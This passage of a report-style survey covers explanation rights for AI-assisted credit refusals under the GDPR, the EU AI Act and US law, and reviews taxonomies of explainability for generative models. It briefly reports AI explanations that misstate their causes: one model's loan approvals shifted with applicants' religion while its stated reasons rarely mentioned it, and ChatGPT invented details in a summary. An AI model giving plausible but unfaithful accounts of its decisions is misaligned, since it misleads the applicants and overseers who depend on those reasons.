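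The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, while "concise" and "intelligible" limit how complete the explanation can be. A bank therefore can't satisfy the CJEU by publishing a language model's parameters or by giving the borrower an explanation that is merely plausible. But the judgment contains no test of faithfulness. The Vienna court asked whether the information must let a person determine whether the decision was based on that information. The CJEU replied that the applicant can check her personal data through the general right of access, and that the firm must explain why its two results differed. It did not order the firm to disclose the list of other people's scores or propose another way to check the explanation.

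The right of access could help the refused borrower more than any explanation method. The Court said that if Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile it actually used, the woman could obtain it through that right. By the same reasoning, the borrower could probably obtain the model's summary, which is also a company's profile of her. She would then see "irregular work" and could point to her employer's letter. The summary wouldn't show why the model ignored the letter, but it might be enough for her to contest the decision.

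If the bank replies that its prompt is a trade secret, the CJEU requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the borrower may see. A country can't exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule, as Austria had done. The Court did not consider a company that can't disclose how its system works because it rents the model from someone else. The bank could still change the borrower's file and rerun the model, which requires no access to the internals.

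### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Under Article 86 (current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*), a person can ask a "deployer", here the bank, to explain a decision it based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

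Article 86 applies to the systems listed in Annex III of the act, except those in point 2. The relevant entry here covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons" (DLA Piper, 2026). A model the bank has set up to recommend approving or refusing loans seems to fit. It is less clear whether the entry covers a general assistant that an officer uses on her own initiative to shorten a long file. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help with such questions, but the final version is not due until August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

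This right requires less of the bank than the GDPR does. The bank could explain the system's role by accurately stating that a language model summarised the file and recommended refusal, and that an officer agreed after reading only the summary. The main elements of the decision would be the debts, the missed payment and the irregular work. Article 86 does not expressly require the bank to explain how the model arrived at its recommendation.

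AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) welcomed the right in Article 86 but doubted its practical impact. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment has probably narrowed its use. Article 86 would matter most to a borrower whose loan officer actually weighed the case herself, because the GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply then.

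It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Under the original act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU amended the act in July 2026 through the AI Omnibus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general start date did not change, except for provisions with their own dates. The text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment on dates does not mention it.

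Read literally, Article 86 has applied since August. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III, so the bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The amended Article 111 gives the bank a stronger argument. If a high-risk system is in service before the Chapter III date, the act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. (Systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline in 2030.) The bank's system might therefore remain outside Article 86 for years.

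Much would depend on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change in design. There is a good case that it should, because banks may replace models often and a new model can change the recommendations for many borrowers. No court appears to have decided this question or whether Article 86 already applies. For now, a borrower refused a loan in the EU has firmer grounds for requesting an explanation under the GDPR than under Article 86.

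### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The law firm Krieg DeVault describes the duty as sending a notice with the "specific principal reasons" for the refusal. Under either EU right, by contrast, the borrower has to request the explanation from the bank. The American borrower also doesn't have to show that the decision was automated.

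The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, published two circulars on how the duty applies to complex models. The 2022 circular dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In it, the CFPB said that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The 2023 circular dealt with the proper use of the sample forms that lenders can base their notices on.

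The CFPB (2025) withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. The agency's list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, includes the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the 2023 one. However, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of the documents and said it would review whether to reinstate some.

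The withdrawal changed neither the statute nor the regulation, so lenders still have to give specific principal reasons. It did remove the agency's official view that opacity is no excuse, so a lender could now try that excuse more easily. But the lender would still have to explain how a notice without specific reasons satisfies a duty to give them. "Our AI system recommended refusal" would hardly be enough, because it includes nothing specific about the borrower's application.

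### Duties on the model's developer

The AI Act also has rules for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the language model the bank uses. These providers must document their models and publish a summary of the content used for training. The rules have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The table compares these duties with the ones above.

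| Source of the duty | Who has to act | Who receives the information | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The bank | The borrower, on request | The procedure and principles applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The bank | The borrower, on request | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The bank, if it lends in the United States | The borrower, in a notice | The specific principal reasons |
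| AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's developer | Authorities, companies that build on the model and, for the summary, the public | Documentation and a summary of training content |

The developer's duties concern the model in general. They might help the bank decide whether the model is suitable for judging loans, but they don't explain any one refusal. The training summary describes the kinds of text the developer collected. Unlike training data attribution, it doesn't identify the documents that influenced the phrase "irregular work". A developer could also comply fully without giving the bank token probabilities or access to the network.

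### Which explanations could satisfy these duties

The next table applies the forms of explanation from the earlier cases to the refused loan. The assessments are our own.

| Form of explanation | What the borrower would learn | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters or a complete account of the mechanism | Everything and nothing | The CJEU has rejected complex formulas and full lists of steps |
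| Feature attribution | Which parts of her file made refusal more likely | Someone has to turn the parts into reasons |
| Counterfactual | Which facts would have led to approval | The answer may vary from run to run |
| Similar past cases | What happened to comparable applicants | It doesn't show how the model used her data, and it involves other people's data |
| Training data attribution | Which documents taught the model to write such a summary | It isn't about her data or her application |
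| The model's stated reasons | A readable account of the refusal | The reasons may not be the ones that mattered |
| A log of the procedure | What the model and the officer each read and did | It doesn't show why the model recommended refusal |

Feature attribution is the most natural way to find principal reasons, but deleting parts of a loan file can be misleading. If the bank removes every mention of the applicant's debts, the model may still recommend refusal because the file is now incomplete, which would make the debts seem not to matter. It would be better to replace them with typical figures, as the Shapley calculation for the credit scorer did, and count how often the recommendation changes. This would identify the facts that counted against her, but it could easily miss the letter, because deleting a letter the model ignored would change nothing, even if ignoring it was why she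 was refused.

The model's stated reasons are the easiest to put in a letter and the most tempting for a bank to use, but they are legally weak because they may leave out a cause. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals, for example, shifted with an applicant's religion, yet its explanations rarely mentioned religion. Such omissions matter particularly under the GDPR because Article 22 also forbids, with narrow exceptions, automated decisions based on sensitive data such as religion. If a formula has three inputs, anyone can see that religion isn't one of them. But a model that reads a year of bank statements may find donations to a church, and the borrower couldn't tell from its stated reasons whether the donations affected the recommendation.

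The officer relied on the debts, the missed payment and the irregular work because those were the points in the summary. A notice that listed them would describe her reasons accurately even if something else had made the model write a harsher summary. That notice would probably not be enough under the GDPR, because the bank has to explain the recommendation if it counts as the decision. In the United States, no court appears to have decided, for a language model, whether the "principal reasons" are only those of the person who signed the refusal or also include what influenced the text she relied on.

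A counterfactual comes closest to what the CJEU suggested, but the bank has to change a fact everywhere it appears in the file. The credit scorer had one number for debt, but the file may mention the same debt in the application, the statements and the letter. If the bank changes only the application, the model might recommend refusal because the documents contradict each other.

Suppose the bank runs the original file 50 times, and the model recommends refusal in 45 runs. When the bank changes the debts from 20,000 to 15,000 and repeats the 50 runs, the model recommends refusal in 28, and with debts of 10,000, in 4. The bank could tell the borrower that a language model summarised her file, that an officer followed its recommendation, and that her debts were the main reason. It could add that with debts of 10,000, the model would have recommended approval in more than nine runs out of ten.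 This explanation is short and she can understand it, but it is less certain that it shows "a different result" in the Court's sense, because the Court was considering a credit score and did not discuss results that vary by chance.

Chance matters more for a borrower whose unchanged file leads to refusal in 26 of 50 runs. The bank ran the model once, and that run could almost as easily have led to approval. Her debts and missed payment made her a borderline case, but a faithful account of the "procedure actually applied" would also have to mention the random draw. The bank could avoid most of the problem by running the model many times for every applicant and following the majority result, but it would have to do so before refusing her rather than after she asks for an explanation.

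## Taxonomies and requirements proposed for generative models

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several taxonomies of explanations for generative models, usually because they think the older ones leave something out. Others reply that the field already has too many categories. The older taxonomies also had faults unrelated to generative models, which are easy to mistake for problems with these models.

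### Faults older than chatbots

In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) reviewed ten taxonomies and found every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. One, for example, separated built-in from post-hoc methods and then repeated the distinction as "in-model" and "post-model". Six methods appeared in more than one survey, and the surveys classified four of them differently.

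Søgaard also noticed that "post-hoc" has two meanings. For a global explanation it means after training, and for a local one it means after the model has produced its output. The difference hardly matters for a credit scorer explained with SHAP, because SHAP is applied after both training and prediction. But a reasoning model writes its chain of thought after training and before its answer, so the chain of thought is post-hoc in the global sense but not in the local one.

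Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, found similar problems in eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. One paper classified LIME as a surrogate model, another as an explanation by simplification, and a third as a feature importance method. All three descriptions are true, since LIME fits a small surrogate model whose weights show how much each input matters. They conflict only if a taxonomy presents its categories as mutually exclusive, as many did.

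Papers also disagreed more fundamentally about how to classify some methods. One paper classed DeepLIFT, but not integrated gradients, as a method that perturbs the input, and another did the reverse. Both methods score a neural network's inputs. One paper called concept vectors, such as the direction for "striped", a "concept model", and another called them a "meta-explanation".

Much of this confusion comes from using one list to classify methods by how they get their information, what they produce and how the result looks. Speith proposes a separate dimension for each, and a method can have more than one value on a dimension. LIME is then local and post-hoc, works by perturbation, and produces both a surrogate and feature scores. The drawback is that dimensions are easy to add. One earlier proposal had more than 30, which is too many to give an overview.

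### Surveys that keep the old division

The 2023 survey by Zhao and colleagues kept the distinction between local and global explanations but also divided methods by how people use the model. According to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), the survey placed feature attribution, probing, concepts and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal calculations) under models fine-tuned for a task. It placed chain of thought and learning from examples in the prompt under prompted models. This division no longer fits well, because developers fine-tune today's assistants and users then prompt them. Anthropic's researchers, for example, drew attribution graphs, a mechanistic method, for a commercial assistant answering ordinary prompts.

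Atakishiyev and colleagues replace global explanation with "mechanistic interpretability", which concerns the model's inner workings, and contrast it with "local explainability", which concerns particular outputs. These categories overlap, because an attribution graph describes inner workings and concerns a single output. They also leave out some explanations, such as an average of SHAP values over many applicants, which is neither local nor mechanistic. The survey's division combines two separate distinctions, how much of the model's behavior an explanation covers and whether it describes inner workings. Speith found the same fault in classifier taxonomies.

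A 2024 scheme by Singh and colleagues counts retrieval as a form of local explanation, alongside feature attribution, written explanations and chain of thought. Retrieved documents help a reader check an answer, but they explain it only if the model used them, and the model may instead have relied on what it learned in training.

The older axes are still in everyday use. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) sorts explanations by scope, method, format and data type, and lists SHAP and LIME as local and post-hoc, much as a 2019 survey would have.

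### Schneider's new axes

*Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) proposes the most detailed extension, starting from the size of the output. A yes-or-no classifier returns one bit, while a generated image can contain millions, so a user can ask many more questions about the image than she could absorb the answers to.

The first new axis is therefore output scope, which is whether an explanation covers one attribute of the output, such as its tone, or all of them. It is independent of the old division into local and global, which Schneider renames input scope. "Why is this letter so cold?" is a local question and "Why are this model's letters so cold?" is a global one, but both concern the same attribute. In the bridge example, a commuter who asked only about the date needed a different explanation from a reader who asked about the whole summary. Output scope captures that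 difference and the old axes don't, which makes it the most useful of the additions. Someone still has to define a numerical measure of coldness.

Interaction scope distinguishes explaining a single input and output from explaining a whole exchange, including why a user gave up halfway. Schneider found no existing technique that explicitly addressed the whole exchange. Research on agents has since partly addressed it by tracing an action to earlier steps, but this research treats the customer's messages as inputs. It would therefore not explain why she confirmed the noon flight without noticing that the plan left out her son. An explanation would have to consider both her and how the agent presented the plan.

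A third axis records the source of an explanation, which can be the model, its optimization, its training data or the prompt. This axis is less clear because it covers both what a method examines and what a developer could change to get better explanations. Influence functions, for example, examine the training data to trace an output to particular documents. Schneider also lists under training data the observation that a model trained on text without words such as "because" would never write them, which is a reason to include explanations in the data.

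The remaining axes include whether a model explains itself, whether the user can ask follow-up questions, and how difficult the case is. Schneider cites some evidence for including difficulty, a 2022 study in which GPT-3's explanations of data labels got worse much faster than people's did as the examples got harder.

Schneider then sorted the existing methods by two of the new properties, source and access. The access table lists all sample-based methods, including counterfactuals, as requiring full access to the model. This is too strict, because CELL finds counterfactual prompts for a model that returns only text, and anyone can change a word in a prompt and run it again. Someone who relied on the table would rule out one of the few methods that work on a closed commercial model.

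### Eight added requirements

Schneider also lists eight "novel and emerging" requirements for explanations. The last column of the table gives our own assessment of whether each requirement would already apply to the credit scorer.

| Requirement | What the explanation should do | The credit scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Help the reader check the output | Applies: she can check the inputs and the arithmetic |
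| Lineage | Trace the output to data and models, and to whoever supplied them | Applies, with fewer suppliers |
| Interactivity and personalization | Let the reader choose what to ask about | Applies, but there is only one number to ask about |
| Dynamic content | Pick out the properties of this output that deserve an explanation | Hardly applies |
| Costs | Be worth the expense, including any value that competitors could extract | Applies |
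| Alignment criteria | Be helpful, honest and harmless | Applies, though three numbers can hardly offend anyone |
| Security | Avoid helping attackers or revealing secrets | Applies: applicants could exploit the formula |
| Uncertainty | Convey how sure the model is | Applies: the score is already a probability |

Of the eight requirements, only dynamic content depends on a rich output. The other seven were reasonable requirements for a bank's scorer too, and Schneider acknowledges that earlier authors had discussed interactivity. Generative models change how hard the requirements are to meet and how much depends on them. For example, a scorer built on the bank's own records has a short lineage, while a chatbot may combine a foundation model from one company, fine-tuning by a second and retrieved documents from a third.

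Some of the requirements conflict with older ones, such as faithfulness. A source written after training can confirm a model's claim but can't have caused it, so an explanation that cites this source can be excellent for verification but not at all faithful. Dynamic content carries a similar risk. Schneider suggests that a system could select what to explain, either to satisfy the reader or to cover the most surprising properties. A system designed to satisfy the reader will favour plausible explanations and may leave out an embarrassing cause.

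Security conflicts with openness. In a 2023 experiment by Schneider and two colleagues, people negotiated prices with a language model. Some asked what criteria it used for its decisions, then exploited the answer to get a better deal. Openness can also be costly for a model's developer, because a competitor can train its own model on the explanations. Researchers built the Alpaca model partly from the outputs of an OpenAI model, which saved them the expense of collecting data from people.

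Schneider keeps the established requirements but relaxes some of them. The robustness requirement is unchanged. Completeness becomes less feasible as outputs grow, and a faithful explanation has to be more abstract to be readable in a reasonable time. This is consistent with attribution graphs, which become readable only after researchers remove the weaker links and group the features.

### Sorting by purpose

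TAXAL, a 2025 framework by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, organizes explanations by their purpose. It has a cognitive dimension (whether the user understands), a functional one (whether the explanation helps with a practical task) and a causal one (whether it traces how the model reached its output). A designer identifies the reader, decides which dimensions matter to that reader, and then picks a method. Written rationales serve the cognitive dimension, attribution and debugging tools serve the functional one, and counterfactuals and tracing serve the causal one. In the framework's medical example, a patient gets a rationale in plain language, while the doctor also gets counterfactuals in case of an audit.

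They link the cognitive dimension to plausibility, the causal one to faithfulness, and the functional one to truthfulness, which means that the explanation agrees with the source material or with outside facts. Truthfulness is a worthwhile addition because it is separate from faithfulness. If a model refuses a loan because it wrongly computed that the applicant's employer went bankrupt, a rationale that mentions the bankruptcy is faithful but untruthful. It is less clear why truthfulness should represent practical use, since a true explanation can be useless, and the false one about the bankruptcy would be very useful to the applicant, who could correct the error at once.

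Starting from the reader makes sense because the airline's developers and the mother of the stranded boy need different things. But the framework assigns methods to dimensions according to their aims. A counterfactual counts as causal even if ten runs are too few to support it, and a rationale counts as cognitive even if it turns out to have shaped the answer. Under these dimensions, the framework still uses the older axes, including scope, stage and applicability. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues illustrate it with cases from law, education, healthcare and public services, and identify validation as an open challenge.

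### Sorting explanations in research

Scientists who study language models also explain them, mostly to other scientists. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) borrows a three-level framework from cognitive science: the function that shaped the system, the solution it seems to have found, and the realization of that solution in the network's weights and units. For 36 + 59, the function would be predicting the next token in text that contains sums. The solution would be the two parallel calculations of the sum's size and last digit, and the realization would be the weights that carry them out. Each account can be correct independently of the others.

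*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), sorts research explanations along four axes: the level at which they describe a model, the kind of analysis they rely on, the period they cover and how widely they generalize. It applies these axes to work on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, and on grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to handle new cases long after it has memorized its training data.

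An axis for time is useful because researchers can't explain a sudden change during training, such as grokking, by examining only the finished network, which is where most of the older methods start. The axis for generality accommodates explanations that fall between "local" and "global". For example, an account of the feature that adds a 6 and a 9 applies well beyond one output but doesn't explain the model's behaviour in general. The taxonomy is meant for researchers and would be of little use to someone who has been refused a loan.

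### One attribution graph in four schemes

The graph that linked Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin is a good test case. The classifications in the table are our own, based on each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Class | Deciding property |
|---|---|---|
| Speith | Local, post-hoc, specific to one type of model | The graph concerns one output |
| Søgaard | Global | Someone first has to fit a transcoder to a large sample of text |
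| Schneider | Mechanistic, with the model as its source | The method takes the network apart |
| Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues | Causal | The graph traces steps to the output |

The sharpest disagreement is over how to separate local from global methods. Søgaard calls a method global if any part of it fits parameters to a sample, which makes probes and concept vectors global and would make transcoders global too. The definition is meant to end borderline disputes, but LIME remains a borderline case. It also fits parameters, yet Søgaard counts it as local, presumably because its sample consists of variants of a single input.

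Both labels for the graph are defensible, because one describes what the explanation is about and the other what is needed to compute it. But a careless reader who sees attribution graphs called a global method may take the Dallas graph as an account of how the model recalls capitals in general. The Stanford researchers warned against this inference.

The graph is also hard to classify by Schneider's output scope, because its class depends on how much the model wrote. The graph explains one token, which is not an attribute like tone. Since the model answered with the single word "Austin", the graph covers the entire output. If the model had written a paragraph about Texas, the same kind of graph would cover only a tiny part of it.

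Taxonomies also disagree about whether chain of thought is a built-in or a post-hoc explanation. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues give "self-rationalizing outputs" as an example of built-in explanation, while Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, in a 2026 paper discussed below, list chain-of-thought explanations among post-hoc techniques. Schneider avoids the choice by treating self-explanation as its own category. This seems the better solution because it identifies the model as the source of the explanation without specifying when the explanation was produced.

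### Whether all the questions are causal

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that new categories can't settle these disputes. He holds that every question about an AI system is causal, and that explanations conflict because researchers don't state which causal model they assume. He sorts the questions into what explains the data, how the model works and why it made a decision. The Stanford report had used "what", "how" and "why" for a different division.

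Formally, Karimi uses a structural causal model, in which a rule determines each variable V from its direct causes and from outside influences U:

V = f(direct causes of V, U)

Such a model supports three kinds of query: what share of people with a debt ratio of 0.5 repay (observation), what would happen if someone set the ratio to 0.3 (intervention), and what this applicant's result would have been with a higher income (counterfactual). Counterfactual queries need causal knowledge, which is why the refused applicant's income target was far too high when the calculation ignored the effect of income on her debt ratio.

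Karimi offers proofs that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for answering such questions accurately and completely. The sufficiency proof is less informative than it sounds, because he defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model. He acknowledges that the harder problem is whether anyone can obtain that model.

A language model is itself a causal model, and a developer can compute every step and change any of them. Karimi therefore praises mechanistic interpretability as "exact causal discovery on a model's computation graph". "Exact" is too strong, because attribution graphs contain error terms and hold attention patterns fixed. He adds that nobody can understand billions of small steps, so researchers need to group them into variables that people recognize. To do so, they again have to decide what counts as one feature and which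 property of the text to explain.

Defining the categories in causal terms doesn't settle disagreements over how to classify methods either. Karimi classifies LIME and SHAP as explanations of how a model works, though most taxonomies classify them as explanations of single decisions. Karimi also classifies concept vectors as explanations of specific decisions, though they summarize the effect of a concept such as "striped" across many photographs.

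*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* distinguishes claims about one fitted model, the observed sample, the wider population and the causal mechanism, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before. It makes no claims about the causal mechanism. This conflicts with Karimi less than it appears to, because "cause" can refer to the model or to the world. Changing the refused borrower's debt ratio to the average raises her score by 0.8, which is a causal fact about the scorer but not evidence that repaying her debts would make her a more reliable customer.

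### Foundations before methods

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) object that researchers invent methods first and ask afterwards what the methods are for. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, also from ICML 2026, they call on researchers to begin by defining the purpose of an explanation, then the properties it needs, how to test those properties and how people will use the result.

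As evidence, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77 percent proposed new methods and 11 percent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. While 56 percent tested faithfulness, only 11 percent included a user study. Just 2 percent studied training data attribution, which may be one reason its methods still disagree so much.

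The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88 percent). The check was small, and an error rate of about one in eight could distort a figure as low as 11 percent. It matters much less for the finding that most papers propose methods. The sample also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that user studies are more common.

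The best counterargument is that deep learning itself grew out of methods that worked before anyone had a theory of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that better predictions on shared benchmarks gave deep learning a clear signal of progress, which explanation lacks. Their reply is persuasive for tools that claim to help a borrower or a doctor. It applies less to research on a model's internals for scientific understanding, which they exempt from their criticism. The swap from Texas to California had a clear signal, because the model answered "Sacramento".

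### A stable score and a changeable conversation

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, doubt that an explanation is something one can extract from a model at all. In their view, people understand a system when it gives them dependable ways to act on it and see what happens. They compare two imaginary tools in a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. The first is a score:

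score = 1.0 (abnormal heart trace) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1.0 (clear non-cardiac cause)

Troponin is a blood protein that indicates heart damage. A patient needs a score of at least 2. One patient over 65 has an abnormal trace and is waiting for her troponin test, so she scores 1.5. When the result comes back raised, the nurse changes one field and the score becomes 2.5, and anyone on the staff can see why.

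The second tool is a chatbot. When a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. It can offer a sensible reason every time, but nothing guarantees that a particular change in the facts will lead to a particular change in the advice.

Pafla and colleagues add that looking inside the model won't necessarily help. Features and graphs are simplified stand-ins, and the concepts in them may come from the researcher. For example, Anthropic's researchers first gave an addition feature the wrong label.

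The clinic scene uses invented dialogue, so it can't show how often real chatbots behave this way. It also understates what the clinic staff could do. They could run the same notes 50 times with raised troponin and 50 times with normal troponin, and count the recommendations. This would give them the kind of dependable handle Pafla and colleagues want, though a slower one than a score on a form. Pafla and colleagues accept that a language model can become easier to explain when a surrounding system adds such structure, and they direct their criticism at open-ended chat.

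### The people around the model

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, also look beyond the model, for a more practical reason. Most people who need an explanation of ChatGPT can't inspect its network, and would learn little if they could. Knowing what activates neuron 2142 doesn't help a student decide whether to trust a summary. When one of the researchers asked ChatGPT to summarize their own paper, it invented author names and added a third dimension to a framework that had two, an error he almost missed.

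They propose three alternatives. The first is to show what other people did with the system's output, when and why. In their example, a salesman follows an AI tool's price recommendation, which comes with a list of the factors behind it, and loses the client. He would have been better off knowing that 65 percent of his colleagues had rejected the tool's prices. For the refused borrower, the equivalent would be a record showing that loan officers often overrule the model because its summaries leave out employers' letters. The record would give the officer a reason to open her file, though it wouldn't explain why the model left out her employer's letter.

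The second alternative uses the model's inputs and outputs. A system can break a question into simpler ones that the user can check, and if the model's answers to those are made up, the user has reason to doubt the main answer. The third alternative is to reveal the "seams", the places where the designers' assumptions don't match the actual use, as when a model trained on North American data is used in South Asia.

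None of the three is faithful to the network's calculations, and Ehsan and Riedl don't claim otherwise. They judge an explanation by whether the user can act on what she learns from it. Such an explanation can be useful even when everything inside the model is secret, but it can't reveal that the model used the applicant's religion unless somebody has already noticed a pattern.

### What people want explained

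Ehsan and Riedl support the first proposal with a study of people who worked with AI systems in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare. The study found that information about colleagues' decisions helped these users judge how far to trust a system and when to contest it. The systems supported workplace decisions, so the result may not carry over to someone using a chatbot alone.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Participants could choose several answers.

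| Question | Answer | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Understanding patterns in data | 20 (58.8%) |
| | Increasing trust | 20 (58.8%) |
| | Debugging | 18 (52.9%) |
| | Complying with regulations | 3 (8.8%) |
| Reason for choosing the method | Easy to implement or well documented | 18 (52.9%) |
| | Popular | 16 (47.1%) |
| | Rigorous research behind it | 10 (29.4%) |
| Main difficulties | Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality | 15 (44.1%) |
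| | Explaining the results to end users | 15 (44.1%) |

The percentages are from the survey, and we calculated the counts from them. Three-quarters of the participants said the methods had helped at least moderately. But eight of the 34 had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, so some of that satisfaction may rest on explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found the methods useful may also have been more willing to take part.

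Feature attribution was by far the most popular category, and its 24 users named 16 different techniques. A practitioner who learns from a taxonomy only that she should use "feature attribution" still has most of the choice to make. The figure for regulation was low, even though legal duties are one of the usual arguments for explanation. This probably reflects who answered, since a bank's compliance department would have given different replies.

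These participants build or study models, so a survey of them can't establish what chatbot users want to know. The schemes of Schneider and of Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues don't establish it either, because their accounts of readers' needs come from earlier literature. The price negotiation provides a little evidence. Its participants asked the model for the criteria behind its decisions, which would be a global explanation in the older terms. They wanted it for a local purpose, to get a lower price in that conversation, and they cared whether the answer was faithful only as far as it helped them do so.
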